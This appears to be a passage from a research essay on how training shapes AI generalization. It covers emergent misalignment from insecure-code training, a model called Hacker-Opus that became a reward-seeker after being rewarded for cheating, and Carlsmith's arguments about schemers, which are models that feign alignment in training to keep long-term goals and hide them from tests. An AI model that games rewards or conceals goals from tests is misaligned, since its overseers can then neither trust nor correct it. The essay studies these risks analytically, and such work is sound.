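Earlier work on "emergent misalignment" makes the result more surprising. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became malicious in general, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In both experiments, more than one behavior fit the training equally well, but the two models generalized differently. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because context matters, since Evans's team found no such effect when the user asked for insecure code for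 a cybersecurity class. Perhaps Hacker-Opus also learned to treat cheating as an acceptable part of being graded.

Astral Codex Ten also describes a proposal by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that quick habits, such as an irritating writing style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to get a high score don't. Nostalgebraist based this on everyday use of two recent models, so it is a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis concerns inductive bias, and nobody could have derived it from the rewards alone.

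### Scheming

The same problem is at its most serious in arguments about schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith considers several kinds of model that could earn high reward. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each episode of training, it could turn out to be

- an aligned model, which wants gold coins in the current episode;
- a model with a slightly wrong goal that leads to the same behavior in training;
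- a reward-seeker, which wants reward in the current episode;
- a schemer, which wants something in the long term, such as gold over all time, and collects coins now so that training won't change its goal.

If all four earn the same reward, neither the strict nor the comparative reading favors any of them. Arguments about scheming therefore have to rely on small differences in reward, on inductive bias or on the order in which a model learns things.

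According to the strict version of the "counting argument", training will probably produce a schemer because there are more ways to be a schemer with high reward than to be another kind of model with high reward. Many long-term goals could motivate a model to scheme, while an aligned model or a reward-seeker needs a fairly specific goal. The argument assumes that SGD is about equally likely to produce each of these models, and Carlsmith isn't convinced that it is. SGD might favor a less numerous kind of model, just as a person who prefers Mexican food may go to a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

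Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument. Many different goals could lead to scheming, and nobody knows which kind of model SGD favors, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless we have another reason to dismiss it. Carlsmith admits that this argument is informal. It relies on ignorance about SGD's inductive bias and would lose its force if researchers could measure that bias.

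Training might also easily overcome a large number of schemer-like goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ such goals for each alternative and points out that 100 training steps would be enough if each step halved the number remaining. But the steps have to remove schemers in particular, and reward can't do that if schemers get as much of it as other models. In the formula for the joint reading, overcoming a bias of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 requires β times the reward advantage to be about 69. An advantage of 0.001 is enough if β is above about 69,000. With a smaller β at that advantage, or with an exact tie in reward, schemers remain more likely.

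If slack is low, small differences in reward could therefore determine whether training produces a schemer. Carlsmith's rough calculation concerned two sources of such differences, the extra computation a schemer uses to decide whether to keep pretending and the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. However, if SGD favors simplicity for its own sake, a schemer could have an advantage even when the rewards are equal.

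Some arguments depend on the path training takes. In one scenario that Carlsmith takes seriously, a model picks up a long-term goal because pursuing it happens to produce good results in training. Once the model understands that it is in training, it behaves well to protect that goal. This can happen without training favoring scheming. A small reward difference matters only afterward, if the schemer's extra reasoning lowers reward enough for further training to remove it.

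Developers could try to prevent this by penalizing long-term or power-seeking behavior before the model understands its situation, when it has no reason to hide its goals. But they may not think of every goal that could cause trouble, and a model trained on much of the internet may understand its situation almost from the start.

In another account, the model already understands training but still has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. SGD then moves it to the nearest goal that earns more. Many goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to the model's current goal. For example, if a model's goal is to get gold coins in this episode, SGD might only have to remove the limit to this episode.

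SGD follows the local slope, so at each step it will move a model toward a slightly longer-term goal only if that goal earns slightly more reward than the present one. It isn't clear that caring a little about next week's coins would help a model collect more of today's. The same problem trapped gradient descent in the shallow valley, where a better solution existed but no downhill path led to it. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection but can't rule out that a network with many parameters offers a gradual path to the longer-term goal.

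Even if it does, other goals may be nearer than a schemer-like one. A model that has learned to collect round gold objects needs only a small change to have collecting gold coins as its goal, and earlier training has already moved it in that direction. Because training rewards collecting coins, an aligned goal is likely to be nearby, just as a schemer-like goal is likely to be nearby because there are many long-term goals.

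Hacker-Opus offers some evidence about which change is easiest. It already knew a good deal about AI training when it was rewarded for cheating, and it appears to have become a reward-seeker within each episode, with no sign of longer-term goals. This fits o3's growing responsiveness to graders and is modest evidence against the expectation that training will turn such a model into a schemer. But it was a single training run, and a schemer would have a reason to hide its goals from the tests. Qi and colleagues warn that it is already very hard to tell from ordinary behavioral tests that Hacker-Opus is misaligned.
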